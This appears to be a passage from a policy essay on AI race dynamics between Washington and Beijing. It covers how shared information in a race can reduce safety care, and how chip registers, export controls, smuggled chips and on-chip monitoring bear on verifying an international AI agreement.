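Monitoring could backfire if it shows two rivals how close their race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first.

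In one example, two teams each gain nothing if the other wins, and their skill levels are drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either level, both choose full care. A team that cut its care to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to just over 49 per cent.

If both teams know both levels, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, its care cannot exceed 0.3, or the other team could overtake it by taking more risk. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42 per cent.

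| Range of skill | Chance of disaster if neither knows who is ahead | Chance of disaster if both know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |

This assumes that the teams make one choice, can't reach an agreement and, in this example, place no value on a rival's success. Information also does the most harm when the race is close, because a leader that learns it is far ahead can afford to be careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race, such as how decisive an advantage in capability is.

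Companies publish test results and anyone can compare their models, so Washington and Beijing already know that the AI race is fairly close. Inspections would add to the danger mainly if they revealed a secret model that was much better or worse than expected.

Inspectors can also report whether a country is complying without revealing how capable its AI is. The neutral data centre, for example, could report only that a model had passed its tests. Secrecy may be safer while two rivals are racing, but they need information about each other to sustain an agreement to stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

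### How chip controls help and hinder verification

A chip register is possible because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could use export controls to keep AI hardware in countries that have joined an agreement, so that nobody could avoid the agreement by renting chips in a country outside it. The November rule already requires suppliers to ask who uses a data centre and how much computing power they get. This is part of the information a register would need, but it goes to Washington, not to a body both countries have agreed on.

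The controls also give owners of smuggled chips a good reason to keep them off any register, because declaring them could reveal the smuggling routes. On the Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier, if smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents, they amount to about 920,000. One per cent of these in a single hidden data centre could perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

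As American restrictions push Chinese companies towards Huawei, more of their computing power will come from factories whose records Washington can't see. A register of Nvidia chips would therefore cover less of the total each year. The register could include Huawei's chips only if Beijing opened to inspection the factories it is building to escape American pressure. Harack and colleagues say that new monitoring features inside chips might require the active participation of both Nvidia and Huawei, but Washington has spent years trying to limit Huawei's access to technology.

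Verification might also give Washington an alternative to some export controls. It restricts chip sales to every company headquartered in China partly because it can't see how they use the chips. The RAND paper suggests that if chips could verify how they were being used, the United States could sell more of them without helping China's army. Chips that reported their own use would also make it harder for Beijing to let safety tests lapse unnoticed, which was the worry about a "chips for safety" trade.

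Verification could start with an amnesty for smuggled chips. Washington could agree not to punish the Chinese owners of chips that Beijing put on a joint register and opened to inspection, and Beijing could add a sample of Huawei's production to the register. Each government would learn something about the other's computing power that it now has to guess. The plan would meet resistance from American prosecutors opposed to the amnesty and Chinese officials wary of inspectors.
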